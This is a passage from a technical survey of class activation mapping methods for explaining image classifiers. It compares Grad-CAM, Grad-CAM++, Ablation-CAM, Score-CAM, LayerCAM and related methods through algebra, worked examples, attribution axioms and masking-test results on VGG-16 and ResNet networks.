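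The weights come from masking, as in Score-CAM. The best variant measures both how the class probability changes when only the region a channel highlights is left visible and how far it falls when that region is hidden. This takes 2,944 runs of the network across the five layers of VGG-16, whereas LayerCAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Englebert and colleagues compared the methods by insertion score minus deletion score on 2,000 ImageNet images.

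| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM (best variant) | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Zoom-CAM scored slightly higher than LayerCAM on both networks, so there is no evidence in this test that dropping negative gradients helps. The two methods also use different layers and scaling, which might explain the gap. Poly-CAM matched Zoom-CAM on VGG-16 and scored slightly higher on ResNet-50, but it needed much more computation.

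Qiu and colleagues' own method, FG-CAM, also starts from the last layer. It multiplies each feature map there by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight, then passes the results back using relevance propagation rules. With Grad-CAM weights, its Average Drop was 18.7% at the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16 and 19.7% at the second, so the finer grid made the score only slightly worse. This supports the view in *Relevance-CAM* that relevance degrades less than gradients do when passed back through the network, but FG-CAM no longer uses a single weight per feature map in the early layers.

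Recent work still uses gradients. *Region-CAM* (2025) combines gradients and features from every stage, then spreads this information across the image to cover more of each object. *Fusion-CAM* removes weak, noisy regions from a gradient-based map and combines the result with a gradient-free map, adjusting the mixture at each pixel according to how well the two agree.

In *Spatial attention-based multilayer fusion method for high-quality class activation map*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2025) combine maps from several layers, using both channel weights and location weights and giving each layer its own weight. Their maps located objects better than those from the methods they compared against, but did slightly worse on tests of the network's confidence. They attribute the worse results to the removal of background around the object, some of which the network was using.

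## What mathematical analysis shows about the four weightings

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM are closely related to CAM in a network with global average pooling, and a few lines of algebra show exactly how they differ. They diverge much more when a score saturates or when several channels carry the same evidence. Several researchers have tried to determine which weighting is right by stating axioms that a heatmap should satisfy. The axioms reveal real faults, but they don't all lead to the same weights.

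### Networks with global average pooling

Write $m_k$ for the mean of feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ locations, and $w_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class. The class score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k m_k+b$$

and its gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every location of channel $k$. As a result, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, and LayerCAM to CAM without the channels that have negative weights.

In Grad-CAM++, the gradient times the channel's total activation is $(w_k/Z)(Zm_k)=w_km_k$. Every alpha in the channel is then $1/(2+w_km_k)$, and adding up $Z$ equal terms gives the weight

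$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)}{2+w_km_k}$$

Removing channel $k$ lowers the score by $w_km_k$, so Ablation-CAM's weight is $w_km_k/y$, where $y$ is the class score. The slope version, which Desai and Ramaswamy did not use in practice, divides the drop by the channel's total activation instead and gives $w_k/Z$, which is again CAM's weighting. Score-CAM has no such formula because its weights depend on how the whole network responds to masked images.

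The table applies the formulas to three hypothetical channels with no bias term. It leaves out the constant $1/Z$, which cancels out when software rescales the heatmap.

| Method | Weight | $w=2$, $m=0.5$ | $w=1$, $m=2$ | $w=-1$, $m=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, slope version of Ablation-CAM | $w_k$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)/(2+w_km_k)$ | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
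| Ablation-CAM | $w_km_k/y$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Gradients that are uniform across locations also remove the problem that led to Grad-CAM++, which is that channels active at few locations get small weights. Ablation-CAM still gives these channels small weights.

Desai and Ramaswamy wrote in their supplement that Grad-CAM++ is by definition equivalent to Grad-CAM in networks such as Inception and ResNet, so they did not compare it with Ablation-CAM there. But the two methods are not algebraically equivalent in these networks, because Grad-CAM++ discards the negative weights and its denominator reduces the weights of the channels that contribute most to the score.

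The denominator probably matters little in practice. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels before the pooling, so most contributions $w_km_k$ should be far below 2, and Grad-CAM++ should nearly match LayerCAM. At this layer, Cai compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with a variant that equals LayerCAM when no activation is negative, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On ResNet-18, the variant's Average Drop was 19.84%, compared with 19.86% for Grad-CAM++ and 18.73% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the figures were 14.26%, 14.27% and 13.84%, respectively.

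*Beyond Softmax*, a 2025 British Machine Vision Conference paper by Oh and Noh, provides a second set of results. With a ResNet-50 trained to recognize bird species, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM both had an Average Drop of 46.38%, compared with 43.15% for Grad-CAM++ and 43.69% for LayerCAM. When the classifier was replaced and negative weights were set to zero for every method, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM all scored 19.07%. The algebra predicts both patterns. It also predicts that CAM would match Grad-CAM in the first comparison, but CAM scored 44.17%, possibly because Oh and Noh trained a separate network for it.

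The formula also explains a small gap in the Ablation-CAM results. Desai and Ramaswamy expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform almost equally well on ResNet-50, and the average loss of confidence was 31.0% for one and 31.7% for the other. Yet the two methods preserved different amounts of the class score on about 83% of the images, so their maps differed on at least that many. Fu and colleagues proved that the two methods coincide in such networks, but their proof uses the slope version.

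Equivalent methods can distort a comparison or a consensus. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combined up to 11 heatmap methods by keeping the pixels on which they agree most. One of the two networks it used was ResNet-152, which ends in global average pooling. At that network's last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map, so a consensus that included all three would count that map three times.

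### Saturation and redundancy in one example

The methods differ more when the layers after the feature maps are not linear. Take two channels with four locations each:

$$A^1=(1,1,1,0),\qquad A^2=(0,0,0,1)$$

They might respond to two objects of the same class, one covering three locations and the other covering one. Let $T$ be the total activation of both channels, and let the class score be

$$S=2-\max(0,\,2-T)$$

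A fully connected head can compute this with one rectifier. The score rises with the total activation $T$ to a maximum of 2, then stays there. Here $T=4$, so the score is 2 and a small change in any activation does not change the score.

Every gradient is zero, so the Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM maps are blank regardless of how each method combines the gradients.

Ablation-CAM does better. Removing channel 1 leaves a total of 1 and lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the channel's weight is 0.5. Removing channel 2 leaves a total of 3 and the score stays at 2, so its weight is 0. The map shows the large object but misses the small one, because the small object's evidence doesn't raise the score when the large one is present.

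If each object covered two locations, Ablation-CAM's map would be blank, just as with gradients. Removing either channel would leave a total of 2, which is still enough for the full score, although removing both would reduce the score to zero.

For Score-CAM, suppose that masking the image with a feature map leaves that channel's activations unchanged and removes the other channel's. The masked images then score 2 and 1, and the softmax over channels turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so both objects appear in the heatmap. Real masks separate the channels less cleanly.

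The Shapley value gives a fourth answer. Computing it means setting both channels to zero, restoring them one at a time, and recording how much each raises the score. If channel 1 comes first, it adds 2 and channel 2 adds nothing. If channel 2 comes first, each channel adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2, which add up to the class score.

| Method | Weight of channel 1 | Weight of channel 2 | Heatmap |
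|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Score-CAM | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.73, 0.73, 0.27) |
| Shapley values as weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5) |

Ablation-CAM measures what a channel adds when it is added after all the others, and Score-CAM, in this idealized case, measures what it adds before any others are present. With only two channels, the Shapley value is the average of these two measurements. FD-CAM, which switches groups of similar channels off and then switches them on alone, averages much the same two quantities, though its justification does not use the Shapley value.

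Gradients can also recover both objects if a method computes them at more than one point. Suppose all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the activations gives 0.5 at each of the four locations, and the map sums to 2. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms of this kind, on the grounds that ordinary gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features.

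### Sensitivity and conservation

Fu and colleagues derived XGrad-CAM from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that a channel's part of the heatmap, added up over all locations, equal the drop in the class score when the channel is removed:

$$S-S_{\setminus k}=\sum_{i,j}w_kA^k_{ij}$$

Conservation requires that the whole heatmap, before the final ReLU, add up to the class score.

This sensitivity axiom is stricter than an older one with the same name. The older axiom, as stated in *IS-CAM* (2020), requires a feature to receive a non-zero share if it differs from its baseline value and the prediction differs too. Grad-CAM fails even the older axiom in the saturated example, where removing channel 1 halves the score but the channel's weight is zero.

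The two axioms can also contradict each other. In the same example, sensitivity requires the two channels to contribute totals of 1 and 0, while conservation requires the totals to add up to 2, so no weights can meet both requirements. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for weights that satisfy the axioms as closely as possible.

Their solution relies on an identity for networks whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers. For a given image, each rectifier either passes its input unchanged or blocks it, so the layers after the feature maps act as a linear function plus a constant:

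$$S=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}+\varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the later layers' biases, each multiplied by the gradient of the score at its unit. Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the changes that removing one channel causes in the other terms gives XGrad-CAM's weight, which is the average gradient weighted by activation. In the saturated example, the identity is $2=0+2$. The bias term accounts for the entire score, and XGrad-CAM's map is as blank as Grad-CAM's.

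The size of the ignored terms therefore has to be measured. They were small on average over 1,000 images in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. They were large in early layers, so this argument gives little support to gradient-based maps computed at those layers.

The table shows how much each method violated the axioms in VGG-16 on ImageNet validation images. A value of 0 means no error, and 1 means the errors are as large as the quantities the map should match.

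| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |
| Ablation-CAM (slope version) | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |

Ablation-CAM has perfect sensitivity by definition, since the slope version divides the measured drop by the total activation. Its conservation error is more informative. In the saturated example, the drops add up to only half of the class score, an error of 0.5. In VGG-16, they missed the class score by about 15% on average, so the last layers of that network seem to behave much more linearly than the example.

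Grad-CAM++'s large errors may mostly reflect a difference in scale. Grad-CAM++ sums its terms over all locations, whereas Grad-CAM averages them, and its alphas are about one half. On a 14 × 14 grid, this makes its weights roughly 98 times as large. A map that satisfied both axioms except for that factor would have errors of about 97, and rescaling the map would remove them. Fu and colleagues suggest that breaking the axioms may explain why people had trouble telling which class a Grad-CAM++ map was for. The difference in scale cannot explain that, but the loss of negative evidence could, because Grad-CAM++ cannot give a negative weight to a channel whose removal raises the score.

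Another axiom, continuity, requires nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical maps. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) argues that Grad-CAM++ does not in general satisfy four related axioms, because its rectification and ratios of derivatives can make the map change abruptly. One of the four concerns redundant input features and is not well defined for a heatmap, so failing it means little. The other three describe a real risk, but Grad-CAM largely shares it. When the feature maps contain no negative values, the published Grad-CAM++ weight varies smoothly as a positive gradient falls towards zero, and is zero for negative gradients. The jumps come from the gradients, which change suddenly when a rectifier in a later layer switches on or off.

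### Shapley values and LIFT-CAM

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, propose using each channel's Shapley value as its weight. They treat the channels as features that are either present or set to zero, and look for the best description of the class score as a sum of one number per channel. Among such descriptions, only the Shapley values have three properties:

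- The numbers add up to the difference between the class score with all channels present and the score with none.
- A missing channel gets zero.
- If the network changes so that a channel's contribution never decreases in any combination, its number does not decrease either.

VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so an exact calculation would need $2^{512}$ combinations. LIFT-CAM instead approximates the values in one backward pass with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's state with a reference state, here the one where all the feature maps are zero. At a rectifier, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input.

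In the saturated example, the rectifier's input goes from 2 in the reference state to −2, and its output goes from 2 to 0. The output changes by half as much as the input, so each unit of activation receives a credit of 0.5. The two channels get 1.5 and 0.5, which are exactly their Shapley values. Jung and Oh prove that the match is exact when the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in a ResNet, but it is not exact in general.

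Other methods were checked against Shapley values estimated in VGG-16 from 10,000 random orders of the channels. The test measured the cosine similarity between these values and each method's weights, on 500 images from each of three collections. A similarity of 1 means that the weights are proportional to the estimated Shapley values.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
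| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

Ablation-CAM's weights come close to the Shapley values, although each weight measures only one of the many differences that a Shapley value averages. Redundancy between feature maps evidently does not change the relative sizes of the score drops much in this network. It could still shrink all the drops by the same factor, since that would not affect cosine similarity.

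The low figures for the gradient methods are harder to interpret. A Shapley value measures a whole channel's contribution, while an XGrad-CAM weight measures the contribution per unit of activation. Fu and colleagues found that multiplying the XGrad-CAM weight by the channel's total activation gives an estimate within 8.5% of the measured drops. Those drops are almost proportional to the Shapley values on ImageNet, so XGrad-CAM's 0.406 is probably due mainly to the difference in units.

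The units of the weight affect the heatmap because a CAM method then multiplies the weight by the activations. With global average pooling, the Shapley value of channel $k$ is $w_km_k$, so LIFT-CAM gives the same map as Ablation-CAM. The axioms of Fu and colleagues lead to the weight $w_k/Z$, and so to CAM. The Shapley axioms and Fu's both seem reasonable, but they lead to different maps for the same simple network.

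The saturated example suggests that per-unit weights suit a heatmap better than Shapley values do. Using the Shapley values as weights gives the map (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5), which adds up to 5 although the class score is 2, and the small object is a third as bright as the large one. Dividing each Shapley value by its channel's total activation gives 0.5 at all four locations, which adds up to 2.

Cai derives the same map by treating locations instead of channels as the players. The four locations in the example are interchangeable, so each must receive 0.5. This fits how people read a heatmap, in which each cell stands for a location.

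However, his practical formulas do not reproduce this result. He proves that HiResCAM gives each location's Shapley value if the class score is replaced with a straight line whose slope is the gradient at the actual image. Grad-CAM uses the same formula but replaces each gradient with its channel's mean gradient. In the saturated example, the slope is zero, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both produce blank maps. ShapleyCAM adds a term for curvature, but the curvature is also zero there.

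### When a map adds up to the class score

Draelos and Carin proved their result about HiResCAM for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. Such a layer can have a separate weight for every location in every channel, unlike global average pooling:

$$S=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b$$

The gradient at each location is $w^k_{ij}$. HiResCAM multiplies it by the activation and sums over the channels, so each cell of the map is that location's contribution to the class score, and the cells add up to $S-b$. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, so its cells no longer match these contributions.

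A single weight per channel can also highlight a location that does not affect the score, as it did with the background in the two-place example. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that Grad-CAM therefore violates the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that never affects the output receive no attribution. The paper proposes integrating gradients while gradually revealing the locations of a deep feature map. A later proof concerns parts of the image from which the network receives no information, and researchers have tested it with specially built networks.

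LayerCAM does not average gradients across locations, but it sets negative gradients to zero, so its map no longer shows the sum of the channels' contributions at each location. Suppose that at location P one channel contributes 3 to the class score and another, with a negative gradient, contributes −2, while at location Q a single channel contributes 1.5. P's total contribution is 1, which is less than Q's, but LayerCAM drops the −2 and gives P a value of 3, twice that of Q.

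| Method | Location P | Location Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| LayerCAM | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With no bias, the class score is 2.5. LayerCAM's values add up to 2 more than that because it leaves out the negative contributions, and it also reverses the order of the two locations. It shows where the positive evidence is, regardless of any evidence against the class in the same place.

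A ReLU after the sum over channels does less damage, since it changes only locations whose total is negative. Cai argues that it belongs there because a location's Shapley value includes both its positive and its negative evidence, and a map of support for a class should hide the location only if the total is negative.

Draelos and Carin also measured the distance between each map and the locations the network used, for two networks that met the conditions of the proof. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The zeros add nothing to the proof, because the reference was the calculation of the class score, which is the HiResCAM map itself. The Grad-CAM distances are more useful because they show that averaging the gradients changes the maps of trained networks.

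The proof does not extend to networks such as VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers with rectifiers between them. The identity of Fu and colleagues still holds there, so the HiResCAM map sums to $S-\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ now depends on the image, and in a saturated case it can be the entire score.

### Identical probabilities, different maps

Even a map that adds up to the class score may be partly arbitrary. Oh and Noh point out that a softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so many sets of final-layer weights give the same probabilities for every image but different heatmaps.

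Suppose channel 1 is active on a dog and channel 2 on a cat, with equal strength, and the network has global average pooling. The weights for channels 1 and 2 are 2 and 0 for "dog", and 0 and 2 for "cat". The Grad-CAM map for "dog" highlights only the dog. Adding 5 to channel 2's weight for both classes raises both scores by $5m_2$, where $m_2$ is channel 2's mean activation. The probabilities do not change, but the map for "dog" becomes 2.5 times as bright on the cat as on the dog.

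Oh and Noh call this an additive logit shift. They also describe sign collapse, in which subtracting a large number from every weight makes them all negative. The network still classifies every image the same way, but its Grad-CAM maps are blank after the ReLU. The same changes can affect LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM if these methods use the class score.

Maps computed from probabilities are not affected. Cai's formula for a Grad-CAM map of the probability $p_c$ makes the reason visible:

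$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

Here $E_c$ and $E_k$ are the maps for the scores of classes $c$ and $k$, before the ReLU. Any amount added to all the maps cancels in the subtraction. But the map fades as $p_c$ approaches 1. For one photograph of an axolotl, ResNet-18's probability was above $1-10^{-15}$ and the map failed to show the animal. Cai prevents the fading by explaining the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability, but including the class score brings back the dependence on arbitrary shifts.

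How much the argument matters depends on which of the equivalent weights training produces. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a channel's weights over all classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. Shifts as large as the one in the example are therefore unlikely in ordinary training. In a network with global average pooling, subtracting each channel's average weight over all classes would remove the ambiguity.

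Oh and Noh instead copied the classifier, trained the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and used it only for the heatmaps. With ResNet-50 on the bird images, this lowered LayerCAM's Average Drop from 43.69% to 19.07%. LayerCAM already discards negative weights, so the improvement must come from the new classifier. With VGG-16, however, LayerCAM's Average Drop rose from 37.19% to 41.58%. The maps also explain the copy rather than the classifier that makes the prediction, much as CAM explained a modified VGG-16.

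### From the last layer to the image

All these proofs take the feature maps as given. In a ResNet, they cover one pooling step and one linear layer, while almost all of the computation happens earlier. With HiResCAM, one can prove that a cell contributed 3 to the score for "boat", but not which pixels made that cell active. Each cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a cell over the hull may be active because of the water around it.

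The calculations also depend on the definition of an absent channel. Jung and Oh set absent channels to zero, as Ablation-CAM does. A different reference value would give different Shapley values, and the axioms do not determine which one is right.

Agreement with an axiom also doesn't guarantee a good result when the network is given only the highlighted region. On the VOC images, Ablation-CAM's weights had a similarity of 0.888 to the Shapley values, compared with only 0.329 for Grad-CAM++. Yet Jung and Oh measured a worse Average Drop for Ablation-CAM (25.49%) than for Grad-CAM++ (17.20%), which almost equalled LIFT-CAM (17.15%). They note that this measure tends to favour maps with large values.

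## Masking tests: does the network keep its answer on the highlighted region?

A masking test hides part of an image according to a heatmap, runs the network again and records how its confidence in the class changes. If the heatmap marks what the network used, confidence should stay high when only the highlighted region is visible and fall quickly when that region is hidden. The test needs no labelled boxes or human judges, so researchers often use it as evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the network.

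On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM each beat Grad-CAM in the paper that introduced it. But the results depend heavily on the kind of mask. Grad-CAM++'s lead in particular mostly disappears in tests that use only a heatmap's ranking of the pixels.

### Five measures

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed three measures along with Grad-CAM++. They multiply the image by the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, to get the explanation map. Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in the class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence for the explanation map. Over $N$ images,

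$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{Increase in Confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\,\#\{i: O_i>Y_i\}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of images that meet the condition. Win % is the percentage of images on which the network's confidence falls less with one method's highlighted region than with another's.

The table applies these definitions to three imaginary images.

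| | Full image | Explanation map, method A | Explanation map, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Image 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Average Drop | | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Increase in Confidence | | 33.3% | 0% |
| Win % | | 33.3% | 66.7% |

On image 1, method A's drop is (0.80 − 0.40)/0.80, or 50%. On image 2, the network's confidence rises with method A, which counts as a drop of zero. Method B does better on Average Drop and Win %, but method A does better on Increase in Confidence, so the three measures can disagree.

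Insertion and deletion come from the paper on RISE, the method that uses thousands of random masks. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the class probability. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If $p(t)$ is the probability after a fraction $t$ of the pixels has changed, the score in both cases is the area under the curve:

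$$\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears, the deletion score is 0.20. If it falls more slowly, to 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the score is 0.45.

### What the original papers found

The three papers used ImageNet validation images and VGG-16, but they masked the images differently. The table gives Average Drop in percent.

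| Test | What the network sees | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Image multiplied by the heatmap | 46.56 | 36.84 | (Grad-CAM++) |
| Wang and colleagues | Half of the pixels muted | 47.8 | 45.5 | 31.5 (Score-CAM) |
| Desai and Ramaswamy | Top 20% of pixels | 45.15 | 61.33 | 41.52 (Ablation-CAM) |

Grad-CAM++ also did better than Grad-CAM on the other two measures in its own paper. Confidence increased on 17.05% of images, compared with 13.42% for Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ won on 70.72% of all images. On VOC 2007, its Average Drop was 19.53%, about nine points below Grad-CAM's, but confidence increased on fewer images (18.96% against 21.43%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless present the VOC results as support for their method.

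They found an even larger gap on 3,000 sports videos, using a network that classifies short clips. The Average Drop was 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM, so the network lost almost all of its confidence on clips masked with Grad-CAM.

Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 images. Confidence increased on 30.6% of them for Score-CAM, 18.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 19.6% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM also had the best insertion score (0.386, against 0.346 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.357 for Grad-CAM) and the best deletion score (0.077, against 0.082 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.089 for Grad-CAM). These gaps are much smaller than the one in Average Drop, and Grad-CAM++ did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on insertion.

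### The dispute over map size

The results for Grad-CAM++ conflict. Its Average Drop was 10 points better than Grad-CAM's in its own paper and 16 points worse in the supplement to the Ablation-CAM paper. Desai and Ramaswamy argue that the original test favored the method with larger explanation maps, so in their own test they gave every method's maps the same number of pixels.

| Network, visible pixels | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Ablation-CAM |
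|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20% | 45.15 | 61.33 | 41.52 |
| VGG-16, 30% | 43.36 | 60.01 | 38.85 |
| VGG-16, 50% | 40.28 | 53.29 | 34.45 |
| AlexNet, 20% | 80.65 | 78.16 | 76.38 |
| AlexNet, 50% | 80.42 | 79.36 | 76.62 |

Ablation-CAM had the lowest Average Drop in every row. Its lead over Grad-CAM on VGG-16 grew from 3.6 points at 20% of the pixels to 5.8 points at 50%.

The two tests also use different kinds of mask. Multiplying an image by a heatmap applies a soft mask, in which a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.2 keeps a fifth of its value. Keeping the top 20% of pixels applies a binary mask, which keeps or removes each pixel entirely. A binary mask of fixed size depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, but a soft mask also depends on the heatmap values themselves, so a method can lower its Average Drop by making the whole map brighter.

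Taking the eighth root of every value in a heatmap changes only the contrast of the explanation and keeps the pixels in the same order. But a pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.75, so the soft mask leaves far more of the image visible.

The objection to the original comparison is sound, because Grad-CAM++ maps are brighter than Grad-CAM maps. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, measured the brightness of heatmaps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With VGG-16, brightness was 26.3% of the maximum for Grad-CAM++ and 15.7% for Grad-CAM.

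Chattopadhyay and colleagues had anticipated this and also ran a test with binary masks. They hid all pixels below a chosen quantile of each heatmap, so that both methods left the same share of the image visible, and plotted the fraction of the network's original confidence that remained, $O_i/Y_i$, against the quantile. At every quantile, this fraction was at least as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM.

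This test is nearly the same as the one in the Ablation-CAM supplement but gives the opposite result, so the type of mask can't explain the whole conflict. One difference is that the quantile curve uses the plain ratio, while Average Drop counts any rise in confidence as a drop of zero. An image whose confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.50 contributes a ratio of 10 and can offset many losses. The two teams may also have used different code for Grad-CAM++, whose formula varies between libraries.

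The insertion and deletion tests, which use only the order of the pixels, suggest that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are about equal on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues found that each method did slightly better on one of the two tests. When Englebert and colleagues repeated both tests for their Poly-CAM paper, Grad-CAM++ was worse by 0.01 on each. The 61.33% in the Ablation-CAM supplement therefore looks like an outlier. In that test, the network lost more confidence with half the image visible under Grad-CAM++ than with a fifth visible under Grad-CAM.

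### Smaller gains with global average pooling

In ResNet-50, gradients are uniform across locations at the last layer, which removes most of the differences between the methods. The results in the Grad-CAM++ paper fit this. On ImageNet, the Average Drop for ResNet-50 was 28.90% with Grad-CAM++ and 30.36% with Grad-CAM, a gap of 1.5 points. The gap was 9.7 points for VGG-16 and 20.1 for AlexNet, which both have a fully connected head. The share of images with increased confidence was nearly the same for both methods on ResNet-50, at 22.16% and 22.11%.

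Grad-CAM++ still won on 60.51% of the ResNet-50 images. A lead of a thousandth of a point counts as a full win, so a method can have a high Win % even if its scores are barely better.

Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM by only 0.7 points of Average Drop on ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy found similarly small differences when they kept 30% or 50% of the pixels instead of 20%.

Poppi and colleagues got a very different result with soft masks on the same network. Average Drop was 32.99% for Grad-CAM, 12.82% for Grad-CAM++ and 8.61% for Score-CAM. Grad-CAM++ discards channels with negative weights, which leaves more positive values in the map. Its maps were about twice as bright as Grad-CAM's (44.0% against 22.2%), which probably explains much of the gap between the two methods.

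It does not explain why Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who also used soft masks, found a gap of only 1.5 points. The teams may have scaled their heatmaps differently or used different code. In Cai's comparison on the same validation images, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM++, so the studies also disagree about which method does better.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM rank pixels about equally well on ResNet-50. In tests by Englebert and colleagues, all four had an insertion score of 0.65. The deletion score was 0.31 for the first three and 0.30 for LayerCAM.

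### Images unlike any in the training data

When a network's confidence falls, masking tests cannot show whether the visible region lacks the evidence or the masked image is too unlike the network's training data. Photographs used for training rarely have most of the picture missing.

AlexNet shows how large the problem can be. With Ablation-CAM's heatmaps, its Average Drop was 76.4% when only the highest-ranked 20% of pixels were visible and 76.6% when the highest-ranked 50% were. More than doubling the visible area restored none of the lost confidence, so missing evidence is an unlikely explanation. The large blank areas could have disrupted the network's predictions in both cases.

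Average Drop also tends to be lower for more accurate networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ it was lowest on ResNet-50, higher on VGG-16 and highest on AlexNet, the same order as the networks' error rates. They suggest using the measure to find networks that generalize well. But if it depends so much on the network, it is of little use for judging the quality of a heatmap except against others for the same network.

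The replacement for the hidden pixels can matter more than the choice of method. Wang and colleagues used constant values, while Englebert and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image. Both tested VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, though not necessarily the same ones.

| Method | Insertion, constant | Insertion, blurred | Deletion, constant | Deletion, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.357 | 0.58 | 0.089 | 0.18 |
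| Grad-CAM++ | 0.346 | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.19 |
| Score-CAM | 0.386 | 0.59 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| LayerCAM | – | 0.58 | – | 0.14 |

The insertion scores differ by more than 0.2 between the two tests, but by at most 0.04 between methods within either test. Score-CAM's advantage in deletion disappears with the blurred copy.

LayerCAM is better only on deletion. Pixel-level gradient methods show the same pattern more strongly, with good deletion scores and very poor insertion scores. Englebert and colleagues attribute this to gradients highlighting pixels whose change strongly affects the output, even though those pixels alone may not be enough to support the class. The same could be true of the fine detail that LayerCAM adds from early layers.

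The blurred test also supports the earlier doubts about SS-CAM's default settings. SS-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.27 on VGG-16, compared with 0.40 for plain Score-CAM.

Englebert and colleagues warn that blurring doesn't fully solve the problem and call visual inspection the "golden standard". But inspection mostly assesses localization, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

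### Score-CAM and the quantity being measured

Score-CAM computes its weights from masked images, so it gives more weight to regions that do well in nearly the same test that Average Drop later applies to the finished heatmap. Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop and Increase in Confidence as similar to the concept behind their weights.

Average Drop is weak evidence that Score-CAM is more faithful in general, because the test resembles the way Score-CAM weights its channels. The resemblance does not guarantee a good result, since each weight is measured for one channel alone and the heatmap combines hundreds of them. Consistent with this concern, Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 16 points on Average Drop, but in the blurred test on VGG-16 the two methods have the same insertion score minus deletion score.

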